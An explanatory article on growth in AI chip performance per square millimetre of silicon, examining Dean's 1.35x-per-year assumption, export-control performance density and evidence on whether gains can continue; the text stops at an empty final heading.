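# Growth in AI chip performance per unit of silicon area: the 1.35x-per-year estimate and whether it can continue

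## How compute per unit of chip area is measured

The performance of an AI chip per unit of silicon area is the number of arithmetic operations it can carry out each second, divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Forecasts of how much computing power AI developers will have in a few years depend partly on how fast this number grows. One such forecast is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, which is a scenario of rapid AI development up to the end of 2027. Dean calls performance per area "chip efficiency" and assumes that it grows by a factor of 1.35 every year.

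An AI chip is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions at the same time, because training and running a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers (matrices). Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on screens. Nvidia is the dominant supplier, and its H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has become a common reference point for measuring AI computing.

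### From wafer to package

Chip production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of pure silicon, 300 millimetres across in modern factories. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask, or reticle, onto a small field of the wafer, then steps sideways and repeats the exposure until copies of the pattern cover the disc. After many rounds of exposure, etching and deposition, the manufacturer cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies.

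The lithography machine can expose only a field of a certain size, which limits a single die to a little over 800 square millimetres. Nvidia's biggest chips have been close to this ceiling, called the reticle limit, for years. Three successive data-centre GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100, measure 815, 826 and 814 square millimetres, according to a table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast*. With little room left to enlarge the die, Nvidia turned to joining several dies in its Blackwell generation of 2024, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, a study of 102 of the company's products.

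The package is the finished part that goes onto a circuit board. In a current AI chip, it holds one or more processor dies beside stacks of fast memory chips (high-bandwidth memory, or HBM). If a manufacturer puts two dies in the package instead of one, it is still sold as one GPU but is about twice as fast, even though performance per square millimetre of silicon hasn't improved. Dividing performance by chip area removes this effect.

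One way to improve performance per square millimetre is to use a newer process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's dies, gives its nodes names such as N5, N4, N3 and N2. A lower number means a newer process, usually with more transistors (the tiny switches that make up a circuit) per square millimetre, but the number has long since stopped referring to a measured size. Similar names can also refer to different processes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Reveals Hopper H100 GPU With 80 Billion Transistors* notes that the H100 uses 4N, a custom process for Nvidia that is distinct from TSMC's generic N4. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, or about 98 million per square millimetre.

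### Operations per second, and which ones

Performance is harder to define than area because a chip has many peak speeds. These depend first on number format, meaning how many bits the chip uses to store each number and how it arranges them. FP32 is a 32-bit floating-point format, in which the position of the decimal point can vary. FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits, FP8 uses eight and FP4 uses four. Circuits for shorter numbers take up less room, so a designer can fit more of them on the die, and each number also takes less memory. Shorter formats are less precise, though, and can reduce accuracy, so developers often train models in a longer format than the shortest one available.

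Compute per unit of area also depends on the type of circuit. A GPU's ordinary cores each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added tensor cores, which multiply small matrices directly. Each of the first tensor cores could multiply two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and add a third matrix to the result in one cycle, which takes 64 multiply-and-add steps. By industry convention, each step counts as two operations.

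Sparsity also complicates comparisons. Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have been able to skip some multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero. This doubles the peak on specification sheets, but the higher "sparse" peak applies only when the values fit that pattern. They usually don't unless a developer has forced the model into it, so the dense peak, which counts only multiplications the chip carries out, is the better basis for comparison.

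For the H100, Spheron, a cloud-computing company, lists a sparse 16-bit peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second. Half of that is 989 trillion, which agrees with the dense figure of about 990 trillion in Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a survey of 47 AI chips. The calculation is then short:

989 trillion operations per second ÷ 814 mm² ≈ 1.2 trillion operations per second per mm²

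The same division with the chip's other peaks gives very different answers.

| H100 peak (SXM version) | Trillion operations per second | Per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| FP32, ordinary cores | 67 | 0.08 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores, dense | 989 | 1.2 |
| 16-bit, tensor cores, sparse | 1,979 | 2.4 |
| FP8, tensor cores, dense | 1,979 | 2.4 |
| FP8, tensor cores, sparse | 3,958 | 4.9 |

The highest of these peaks is 59 times the lowest, on the same chip. Comparing an older chip's dense 16-bit peak with a newer chip's sparse FP8 peak would show a fourfold gain even if the two chips were identical. A growth rate therefore means little without knowing the number format and whether the peaks are dense or sparse.

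Even for a single number format, compute per unit area can vary between chips with the same die design. The full H100 design contains 18,432 ordinary FP32 cores, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the versions on sale have 16,896 or 14,592 of them switched on. This is partly because some manufacturing defects are almost inevitable on a die this large, and spare cores let Nvidia sell chips that it would otherwise have to scrap. The disabled cores still take up area. Spheron lists a sparse 16-bit peak of 1,513 trillion operations per second for the H100 on a plug-in PCIe card, which works out to about 0.93 trillion dense operations per second per square millimetre. That is a quarter less than the figure for the version in the table, which has the same die area of 814 square millimetres.

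### The export rule's version

The US government uses its own per-area measure, performance density, to control chip exports. In October 2022 it restricted the export to China of chips that passed both a threshold for computing performance and one for the speed of links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had nearly the same silicon as the A100 and H100 but slower links. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed threshold with one for performance density.

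Performance density rests on another quantity, total processing performance (TPP). The definitions are the same in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in mm²

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the specification sheet. Bit length is the length of the longest input to the multiplication. Only peak rates for dense computation count, and if a chip supports several number formats, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP.

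For the H100 in 16-bit format, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. In FP8 it is 1,979 × 8, also about 15,800, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The ordinary FP32 cores reach only 67 × 32, or about 2,100, so they are left out. Dividing 15,800 by the chip's area of 814 mm² gives a performance density of 19.4. Dean quotes the same values for the H100 and uses them to convert other chips into "H100-equivalents".

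Performance density multiplies operations per second by bit length, so halving the bit length cancels a doubling in speed. Suppose a new chip adds an FP4 mode twice as fast as its FP8 mode but is otherwise unchanged. Its peak operations per second per square millimetre doubles, but its performance density stays the same. Growth in performance density therefore leaves out most of the gains from shorter number formats, which growth in the highest available peak fully includes.

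The rule counts the area of every logic die (a die that computes rather than stores data) made with non-planar transistors, in which current flows through a raised structure instead of along the flat surface of the silicon. In practice this means nodes of about 16 nanometres and below, according to a guide to the 2023 rule from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Commerce Department official clarified in a briefing that the whole die counts, including its caches (small, fast on-die memories), but that separate memory stacks do not. The H100's area is therefore the 814 square millimetres of its one processor die. For a package with two such dies, the area would be the sum of both.

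The Bureau of Industry and Security included area in the rule to stop buyers from getting round the limit on total performance by purchasing more, smaller chips. If an H100 were divided into four equal working chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the rule's total-performance threshold of 4,800, and the four together would match the original. But each would still have a density of 19.4, because area shrinks along with performance. The rule places a data-centre chip in the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The quarter-size chips would meet the second condition.

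CSET explains that lowering the TPP threshold to 1,600 for all chips would also have caught discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips, which officials did not want to control. Density separates older chips that need a lot of silicon to reach 1,600 from modern chips that need little, so it is a rough proxy for how advanced a chip is. A further test, whether the seller designed or marketed the chip for data centres, excludes most gaming chips. The strictest controls are hard to evade because a single-die chip with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 811 square millimetres to get its density below 5.92. That is nearly the largest die that anyone can print, and a lower tier of controls would still apply to the chip.

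Export rules can also combine TPP with measures other than chip area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between the processor and its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second, regardless of its performance density.

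### From two chips to a yearly rate

Two chips and two dates are enough for a growth rate:

yearly factor = (later value ÷ earlier value)^(1 ÷ years between them)

If one chip delivers 1.2 trillion operations per second per square millimetre and another, three years later, delivers 3.0 trillion, performance per unit of area has grown by a factor of 2.5. The yearly growth factor is the cube root of 2.5, or about 1.36.

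The exponent makes the result sensitive to dates. The factor would be 1.58 if the two chips in the example were two years apart and 1.26 if they were four years apart. Nvidia typically announces a chip months before customers receive it in volume, so using announcement dates instead of shipping dates can noticeably change the rate when the chips are only a generation apart, though it hardly matters over a decade. With many chips, researchers usually fit a straight line to the logarithm of performance so that the rate doesn't depend only on two end points, which may be unusual.

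Researchers often report such trends as doubling times. A quantity that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. The 1.35 figure comes from Epoch AI's survey, which found that FP32 performance per chip doubles every 2.3 years (2^(1/2.3) ≈ 1.35). The survey's uncertainty range is 2.1 to 2.6 years, or a yearly factor of 1.39 to 1.31. Del Sozzo and colleagues, who look only at Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and count tensor cores together with ordinary ones, find that dense 16-bit performance per chip doubles every 1.43 years, which is a factor of 1.62 a year.

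Small differences in the yearly growth factor compound quickly. At 1.35x a year, performance is 4.5 times as high after five years and about 20 times as high after ten. At 1.62x a year, it would be 11 times as high after five years.

### Why area, and what it leaves out

Area is a sensible denominator because chip factories measure their capacity in wafers per month, and a 300-millimetre wafer has a surface of about 70,700 square millimetres regardless of die size. That is enough for at most 86 dies the size of the H100, before losses at the round edge or from defects. If every square millimetre delivers 35 per cent more computation than a year ago, the same number of wafers provides 35 per cent more computing power, and a forecaster can estimate growth in wafer output separately.

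The separation is not quite complete, because an AI chip also needs memory stacks, which come from other companies' factories, and advanced packaging to connect them to the processor. Dean treats wafers, packaging and memory as three separate limits on production, and expects packaging and memory to be the tighter ones up to 2027. The area of the processor die includes none of this additional silicon or factory time. It also doesn't reflect memory speed, although a processor that has to wait for data benefits little from high peak performance.

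The measure also leaves out price. A wafer from a newer node costs more than one from an older node, so a gain per square millimetre is not an equal gain per dollar. The term "chip efficiency" can also be confused with energy efficiency, which is a different quantity. Epoch AI found that FP32 operations per second per watt doubled only every 3.0 years, or grew by a factor of 1.26 a year.

The figures so far are for peak performance. The peak on Nvidia's specification sheets assumes the boost clock, a speed that the chip can hold only for a limited time before it draws too much power and overheats. Real programs also lose time waiting for memory and for other chips. Epoch AI estimates that developers reach between 20 and 70 per cent of peak performance when training AI models, depending on the size of the model and how they divide the work among chips. Dean assumes 40 per cent. At that level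 an H100 performs about 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or roughly half a trillion per square millimetre. Peak and actual performance per square millimetre grow at the same rate as long as this share stays constant from one generation to the next, but actual performance grows more slowly if memory falls behind and the share drops.

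## The view that 1.35x per year will hold

Dean forecasts that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow about 2.25x a year, with performance per unit of area growing 1.35x and chip production growing 1.65x. Dean takes the 1.35x from Epoch AI's historical trend, then checks it against the reported and rumoured performance of Nvidia's next chips.

There is a good case for expecting the rate to hold. GPU speeds grew at a steady pace for nearly two decades, through many process nodes, and people could have predicted this growth without knowing where each improvement would come from. Three years is also a short time to extrapolate. A data-centre GPU takes several years to develop, so engineers were already working on the chips of 2027 when Dean published the forecast in April 2025.

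### The check on coming chips

Dean's check compares three Nvidia GPUs. The H100 was the standard AI chip in 2024. Dean expected the B200, from the Blackwell generation, to be in wide use in 2025 and 2026, and the R200, from the next generation, Rubin, to be standard in 2027. Rubin was not yet on sale, so its figures are projections.

| GPU | 16-bit peak (trillion operations per second) | Silicon area (H100 = 1) | Performance per area (H100 = 1) |
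|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 | 2,500 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Rubin (projected) | 6,000 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

The H100 has one large processor die and the B200 has two, which doubles the area. Dean expected Rubin to have 1.2 times as much silicon as the B200, or 2.4 times as much as the H100. Rubin would then be six times as fast as the H100 on 2.4 times the area, so 2.5 times as fast per square millimetre. Over three years, that gives:

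2.5^(1/3) ≈ 1.36

This is almost exactly Epoch AI's rate.

Dean assumes that Rubin gains 1.2x over the B200 from its larger area, 1.7x from the move from TSMC's N4 process to N3, and 1.1x from everything else. Most of the 1.7x would probably come from higher transistor density. Dean bases the 1.1x on the previous generation. The B200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100 with twice the silicon on the same class of process, so the remaining 1.25x must have come from other improvements. Dean lowers this to 1.1x for Rubin, assuming Nvidia would find fewer such improvements while also moving to a new process.

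The product of these factors is 2.24, slightly less than the 2.4 needed to go from 2,500 to 6,000 trillion operations per second. With 2.24, Rubin would reach about 5,600 and the yearly rate would be 1.33x, which is still close to the trend. Dean gives all of these numbers as approximations. The size of the process gain matters more than this discrepancy. If N3 gave 1.4x instead of 1.7x and the other factors stayed the same, the rate would fall to 1.24x.

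Most of the growth in the check comes from Rubin, which did not exist yet and would have to double the B200's performance per square millimetre. The B200 improved on the H100 by only 1.25x per unit of area. Dean puts about 20 months between the two chips when comparing their prices, which makes the gain 1.14x a year. Even this may be slightly too high, because Epoch AI's hardware data list 2,500 trillion operations per second for the version of the chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems but 2,200 for the ordinary B200, which would be only 1.1 times as fast as the H100 per unit of area.

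This pattern alone is not a reason to reject the check. The H100 and B200 both use an N4-class process, so one would expect a small step followed by a large one. Performance per dollar has moved similarly. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, reports that performance per dollar has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell. A fair test of the per-area rate should therefore include at least one change of process. Dean's does, but the gain from that change is a projection.

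The three-year interval is also open to question. Dean counts from 2024, when the H100 is the standard chip, to 2027, when Rubin is. But a table of power use in the same forecast puts the H100's peak usage in 2023–2024 and Rubin's in 2027–2028, four years later. A 2.5-fold gain over four years is only 1.26x a year. Launch dates also suggest a gap of about four years, since Epoch AI dates the H100 to September 2022 and Dean expected mass production of Rubin in late 2026. Four years seems the better choice for a forecast of what factories produce each year, because by Dean's estimate Nvidia had already shipped 650,000 H100s in 2023.

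Dean also expects Rubin to use about 3,300 watts per GPU at the data-centre level, compared with 1,700 for the B200. Per square millimetre, that is an increase of about 1.6x. Some of the projected gain per unit of area would therefore depend on supplying more power to the same area of silicon and removing more heat from it.

### From the best chip to the average chip

Factories keep making older and weaker chips alongside the newest ones, so a forecast of total computing power needs an average across all of them. Dean gives this average as a multiple of the H100's performance density (a measure used in export controls), which is 19.4.

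| Year | Average performance density (H100 = 1) | In export-rule units | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.66 | 12.8 | – |
| 2024 | 0.90 | 17.5 | 1.36x |
| 2025 | 1.22 | 23.7 | 1.36x |
| 2026 | 1.64 | 31.8 | 1.34x |
| 2027 | 2.40 | 46.6 | 1.46x |

The average starts well below the H100 partly because many of the chips that Nvidia shipped in 2023 were A100s and their Chinese-market version, the A800. Growth then follows the trend until 2027, when the trend alone would give about 2.2. Dean raises this to 2.4 because the AI 2027 scenario has AI systems automating some chip design by then, mostly for chips that specialise in running finished models, although Dean also notes that gains of 1.35x a year keep getting harder to achieve. (Rubin's increase in area over the H100 is also 2.4x, but that is a coincidence.)

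To get this table, Dean has to assume that the average chip improves as fast as Nvidia's best one. Dean defends this assumption on the grounds that Nvidia makes most AI chips and that its rivals' products, such as Google's TPUs, depend on the same advances in manufacturing, especially at TSMC. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) provides some evidence for the manufacturing part of this argument. In its data on 4,031 processors released since 2000, GPUs from the same TSMC process size had similar transistor densities, whether AMD or Nvidia had designed them. Average performance can still grow faster or slower than the best chip's for a few years, depending on how quickly buyers stop ordering old models.

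### Where the figure comes from

Dean credits the 1.35x figure to Epoch AI, and it matches the per-chip FP32 trend in the 2023 survey. Dean also takes a power-efficiency rate of 1.26x a year from Epoch AI, and that rate matches the survey too, so the survey is probably the source of both.

Researchers commonly used the survey's 47 chips in notable machine-learning experiments between 2010 and 2023. Epoch AI had FP32 speeds for 45 of them. It also examined 1,948 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, most of which were not common in AI work, and found nearly the same growth rate. This larger group is the main reason to call the trend long and regular, because a few dozen AI chips over 13 years would be much weaker evidence.

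Epoch AI estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It drew 1,000 random samples from its list of chips and fitted the trend to each. The middle 90 per cent of the results gave the survey's range of 1.31x to 1.39x a year. Over three years, these rates would give a gain of between 2.2x and 2.7x, so Dean's 2.5x is well within the range. But the interval only covers sampling error in the estimate of past growth. It doesn't include the chance that the trend changes, so it would be much too narrow as a range for 2027.

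Epoch AI's later update, *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (Rahman, 2024), reports that 16-bit performance has grown by 36 per cent a year and 32-bit performance at a similar rate. The data now include chips from 2025. Dean may have had this version in mind instead of the 2023 survey, but it would make little difference, because both measure performance per chip.

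### Per chip or per area

Dean takes a growth rate that Epoch AI measured for whole chips and applies it to performance per square millimetre of silicon. The two rates are equal only if chips stay the same size. If chips get bigger, performance per unit of area grows more slowly than performance per chip.

Sun and colleagues found that the largest GPU dies grew over the years they studied, and that the power of flagship GPUs rose from about 150 watts to about 300. The increase in power slowed after about 2010–2012, as chips approached the limits of air and water cooling. Clock speeds tripled, from around 600 megahertz to 1.8 gigahertz, which Sun and colleagues consider the most important cause of faster GPUs.

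A larger die makes the per-chip rate misleading because it raises performance per chip but not per square millimetre. A higher clock speed raises both by the same proportion. Extra power can support either a larger die or a higher clock speed. Sun and colleagues found that power per square millimetre stayed roughly constant across most process sizes, which suggests that much of the extra power went into larger dies.

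They give no yearly rate for the growth in area, so any correction is rough. If flagship dies doubled in size over 15 years, their area grew by about 1.05x a year, and 1.35x per chip would mean 1.29x per unit of area.

For the chips in Epoch AI's survey, the correction is probably smaller, and the mistake in units seems unlikely to have made much difference up to 2023. Epoch AI describes their die sizes as only "slightly increasing", and finds that the number of transistors per chip doubled every 2.9 years, or grew 1.27x a year. If area grew by 1 or 2 per cent a year, transistor density grew about 1.25x a year and FP32 performance per unit of area about 1.33x. Researchers could check the growth in area directly, because Epoch AI's current hardware dataset records die sizes where they are available.

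After 2023 it makes a large difference, because Nvidia began to put two large dies in each package. Epoch AI counts the B200 as one chip in its data, as it does the Tesla K80 of 2014. The K80 was a card with two GPUs and 1,122 square millimetres of silicon, more than any single die can have. Products like it were unusual then, but two dies are now standard in Nvidia's leading AI chips.

If the per-chip trend had continued, the leading GPU of 2027 would be about 2.5 times as fast as the standard GPU of 2024, a speed the B200 had already reached. Dean instead projects a sixfold increase, or 1.82x a year per chip. Rubin has 2.4 times the H100's silicon, so if it had only followed Epoch AI's trend, its performance per unit of area would hardly have improved. Dean's check therefore can't confirm the per-chip trend that Epoch AI measured. At best it supports a per-area trend with the same rate,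 and the history can reasonably be read that way only because die sizes changed so little before 2024.

Another problem is that Epoch AI's 2023 rate is for FP32 on ordinary cores, while Dean's check uses 16-bit operations on tensor cores, and performance on the two has grown at different rates. In Epoch AI's data, the 16-bit tensor peak is about 8 times the FP32 peak on the V100 of 2017, 15 times on the H100 and 35 times on the B200. The B200's FP32 peak is slightly lower than the H100's, even though it has twice the silicon. Nvidia has evidently prioritized the circuits that AI developers use most. The FP32 trend is therefore weak evidence about 16-bit tensor performance. In recent years it would have underestimated that performance's growth, which fits the faster rate of 1.62x a year per chip that Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

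### What is left of the case

The check on coming chips doesn't depend on Epoch AI's trend, and it uses the right units, 16-bit tensor operations per unit of silicon area. But the result depends heavily on Rubin. If Rubin reached 5,000 trillion operations per second on the projected area, the yearly rate over three years would be 1.28x, and at 7,000 trillion it would be 1.43x. This range is wider than Epoch AI's interval for the whole historical trend, and Dean's figures for Rubin were partly based on rumours. Nvidia gave more concrete details of Rubin at its GTC conference in 2025, but Dean notes that the forecast doesn't include them.

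Several of the other inputs were judgement calls, such as the 1.1x for miscellaneous improvements and the choice of three years instead of four. Someone who already has a trend in mind can easily choose values that fit it without meaning to, so the close match between 1.36x and 1.35x is less impressive than it looks.

Dean later gave a better argument for the rate. It deals with area directly, so it avoids the per-chip problem. Writing on the forum LessWrong as romeo, Dean attributed the 1.35x, for a fixed number format and sparsity, to growth of about 1.25x a year in transistor density and about 1.1x a year from Nvidia's chip design. The density figure agrees with the transistor counts in Epoch AI's survey. The design figure is close to the 1.14x a year that Nvidia achieved between the H100 and the B200 without a major change of process, although Dean may have had that comparison in mind.

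It also makes the view easier to test. For density to grow by 1.25x a year, TSMC would have to deliver a 1.7x gain about every 2.4 years. Dean expected a gain of that size from the whole move from N4 to N3. If each new process gave only 1.4x, TSMC would need to introduce one every 18 months.

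## The view that gains are getting harder and will slow

Dean expects the 1.35x rate to hold for only a few years. The forecast describes gains of that size as "harder and harder to achieve". In a forum discussion about the years after 2028, Dean, again writing as romeo, estimated that performance per unit of area would grow about 1.2x a year. Over ten years, growth of 1.35x a year would multiply performance by about 20, and growth of 1.2x a year would multiply it by about six.

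Two reasons to expect a slowdown are that transistors can't shrink indefinitely and that each round of shrinking seems to take more research than the last.

### After the spending boom

The discussion followed Vladimir Nesov's post *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), in which he argues that AI developers can't keep raising their spending at the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. He expects that once spending levels off, the largest training systems will grow only as fast as price-performance (the operations per second that a dollar buys), or about 1.4x a year.

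Dean thought this was too low and suggested multiplying growth in performance per unit of area by growth in chip production instead. Even if production grew by only 1.2x a year, growth in performance per unit of area would have to slow to 1.16x for the product to be 1.4x. Dean expected some slowing but would not have bet on a figure that low, and chose 1.2x as a median guess.

Dean later gave a more detailed estimate, assuming nobody builds artificial general intelligence before 2045. He expected growth in transistor density to fall from about 1.25x a year to between 1.1x and 1.2x, with occasional jumps from new ways of computing or making chips. Performance per unit of area would then grow by about 1.25x a year on average. His density estimate may be too high. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, TSMC's N2 process increases density by a little over 1.15x. Spread over two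 years, that is about 1.07x a year, which is below Dean's range.

Nesov called the 1.4x an anchor, a concrete figure to start from and then adjust. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, continued for decades even though people always found it hard to predict what would sustain it. For the same reason, Nesov was wary of subtracting particular gains from the trend as "one-time". Much of the trend probably consists of such gains, and people apply the label to the ones they happen to know about.

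This is a good reply to anyone who lists the improvements Nvidia has already used up and concludes that growth must stop, because such a list never includes the next improvement. But it is a better defence of price-performance than of performance per unit of area, because price-performance can improve in more ways. Nvidia (2026) reported a gross margin of 75 per cent for the quarter to July 2026, so it could cut prices a long way without changing its chips. Nesov also pointed out that the rest of the data centre might keep getting cheaper even if the chips stopped improving. Neither would add any operations per square millimetre, so one can accept 1.4x per dollar and still expect much slower growth per unit of area. Nesov thinks that growth in transistors per die has mostly stopped, while Dean thinks that it has slowed by a factor of two at most.

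Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, raised a more pessimistic possibility. If hardware progress depends on exponentially growing research budgets, and AI chips fund most of that growth, then research spending would level off when AI chip sales do. Todd thought gains in hardware efficiency might then drop to nearly zero, although demand for mobile phones might still fund enough research to prevent this.

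Nesov replied that semiconductor advances take many years, so most of the benefits of the current boom have yet to appear. The 2030s could turn out well if research money matters as much as Todd suggests. But if it has not clearly mattered in recent years, there is less reason to expect a plateau in spending to be so damaging. Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected unusually large gains per dollar before 2030, partly because of increased research spending.

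### A plateau by the 2030s

Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, from 2022, puts dates on the physical limit. It uses the large group of 1,948 GPUs that also appears in Epoch AI's 2023 survey. Epoch AI started with 21 features of these chips and found that two of them, the number of cores and the process size in nanometres, were enough to account for 95 per cent of the variation in FP32 performance:

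log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.919 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.397 × log₁₀(process size)

The H100 came out after the period the data cover, so it provides a rough test of the formula. For a chip with 16,896 working cores made on a 4-nanometre process, the formula gives about 52 trillion FP32 operations per second, while the H100's real figure is 67 trillion.

In these data, the number of cores grew by about 1.29x a year and process size shrank by about 14 per cent a year. Putting both rates into the formula gives performance growth of 1.34x a year, most of it from added cores. But designers could add so many cores largely because transistors were shrinking.

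Epoch AI then extrapolates both features until they reach limits. It assumes transistors can't get smaller than 0.7 nanometres, the width of the thinnest part of a prototype transistor from 2020 and not much wider than a silicon atom. Heat, or electrons leaking through very thin barriers, could stop the shrinking earlier, so Epoch AI uses a range of possible limits, mostly below 3 nanometres.

When transistors stop shrinking, designers can still fit more cores on a chip by using fewer transistors per core. The lowest count for any GPU in the data was about 600,000 transistors per core, and the lowest for a GPU used for machine learning was about 2.4 million. Epoch AI expects the limit to be between the two. The H100 has about 4.7 million per working core, so that range implies it could have two to eight times as many cores with the same number of transistors. Once that limit is reached, the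 predicted performance is flat.

Epoch AI ran the projection 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In the median run, the leading GPUs reach the limit on transistor size in about 2030 and the limit on core size in about 2033. Performance begins to plateau between 2027 and 2035, at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion FP32 operations per second. A 2022 industry roadmap cited by Epoch AI similarly projected that the shrinking of basic chip dimensions would level off around 2028.

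Nvidia's Rubin, which went into full production in 2026, has an FP32 peak of about 130 trillion operations per second. That is above the bottom of the predicted range, but the top is almost eight times Rubin's peak. If performance grew 1.35x a year, the leading GPU would reach the top in about 2033. Rubin's total performance therefore fits the prediction well enough, but it is weak evidence about whether there will be a plateau.

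Rubin has two large processor dies, each performing about 65 trillion operations per second, slightly less than the H100 achieved with its single die in 2022. By this measure, growth has already stopped. This is because Nvidia has been using its additional transistors for tensor cores, which Epoch AI's model leaves out, and not because of transistor size.

FP32 performance on ordinary cores has therefore become a poor measure of AI chips. *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forum post in which a forecaster reviews earlier predictions about hardware, argues that AI chips improved so fast that the effect of smaller transistors was hard to see. It attributes part of the improvement to designers putting many of the transistors into systolic arrays, which are grids of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours.

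The physical argument still applies to tensor cores, since they are also made of transistors. But the model can't provide a ceiling for them, because its limit on transistors per core comes from data on ordinary cores.

The dates are also uncertain. Epoch AI acknowledges that process size is more of a label than a measurement, but uses it because it has historically tracked the smallest dimension of real transistors. Manufacturers are now planning processes with "1.4 nm" in their names, which would be past the midpoint of Epoch AI's range of limits, whatever the actual size of the transistors. The model also leaves out stacked chips and assumes that transistors keep shrinking at their past rate until they hit the limit. If research gets harder, growth would be slower and the plateau would come later.

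Two other results in the same study suggest that 1.35x may overstate even past growth. The performance of the leading GPUs doubled every 2.69 years, or 1.29x a year, compared with every 2.34 years, or 1.34x a year, for the median GPU. Epoch AI's best guess is that the leading chips had become harder to improve and the others were catching up. The area of the average die also roughly doubled within a decade, or about 1.07x a year. Dividing 1.34x by 1.07x gives growth of 1.25x a year per unit of area.

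The correction is smaller for the chips in Epoch AI's 2023 survey, whose die sizes hardly changed. But if the historical rate for GPUs in general is closer to 1.25x, Dean's long-run estimate of 1.25x implies little slowdown.

### How much design can add

If transistor density grows more slowly, better design would have to make up the difference. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The accelerator wall*, tried to measure how much it had contributed in the past. They divide any improvement between two chips into two factors:

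total gain = gain from physical resources × gain from specialised design

They estimate the physical factor from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. Their model uses only a chip's process, die size or transistor count, clock speed and power limit to predict its performance. Power matters because a large modern chip can't run all its transistors at full speed without overheating. In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip on a 5-nanometre process loses about 70 per cent of its potential throughput if limited to 800 watts.

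Whatever the physical factor doesn't explain is the "chip specialization return". It includes better circuits, but also better software and algorithms.

| Chips and task | Total gain | Gain from specialised design |
|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-mining chips, speed per unit of area | 510x | 1.7x |
| Video-decoding chips, speed | up to 64x | below 1x for the fastest chips |
| GPUs, game frame rates, 65 nm to 16 nm | 13x to 16x | 1.0x to 1.6x |
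| Reprogrammable chips, image-recognition networks | about 9x to 24x | up to 6x |

The Bitcoin result is the most directly relevant in one respect, because it measures performance per square millimetre. Better transistors account for 307x of the 510x gain, and specialised design did not improve in the last two years of the data. Miners had earlier gained roughly a thousandfold per unit of area by replacing ordinary CPUs with purpose-built chips. Fuchs and Wentzlaff find that switching to a new kind of hardware brings such a jump once, after which progress again depends mainly on transistors.

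For GPUs, they used 24 popular video-game benchmarks. In the five they show in detail, from three games, frame rates rose fourfold to sixfold in about six years, or roughly 1.27x to 1.34x a year. Design contributed between 0.99x and 1.06x a year. Dean's explanation of the 1.35x trend requires about 1.1x a year from design, which, on this evidence, is more than GPU designers used to achieve.

Fuchs and Wentzlaff also found that the first GPU designs on a new process used their transistors less effectively than the last designs on the old one, and that returns improved as the process matured. The 1.14x-a-year gain from the H100 to the B200 comes from the favourable part of this cycle, because the B200 was a second design on the same class of process. The average over a whole cycle is probably lower. Dean's check on Rubin partly allows for this by assuming a design gain of 1.1x for the entire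 step from the B200, but assuming a steady 1.1x every year does not.

The obvious weakness of this evidence is that the GPUs were rendering games. The data also end in 2017, the year Nvidia introduced tensor cores. Neural networks were the exception even in the original study, where specialised design improved their results on reprogrammable chips by up to 6x. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured, and the fastest designs were already ahead because they used more of the chip's resources.

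Developments since then are hard to reconcile with an early end to gains in AI chip performance. The ratio of peak 16-bit tensor performance to peak FP32 performance was roughly four times as high on the B200 as on the V100 of 2017, so the gains continued after the jump in 2017. But part of the increase came from giving tensor cores a larger share of the chip at the expense of other circuits, and that share can't keep growing indefinitely.

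How soon design gains run out depends on how much freedom designers have. Bitcoin miners must all compute the same fixed function, and there is a limited number of ways to build a circuit for it. Multiplying matrices is also a narrow task, and as with graphics, designers speed it up mainly by adding more identical units. According to a summary of the argument on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, this kind of parallelism depends on a growing supply of transistors and enough power to switch them on. Unlike miners, however, AI developers can change the calculation itself, for example by training a model to work with shorter numbers.

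### More research for each step

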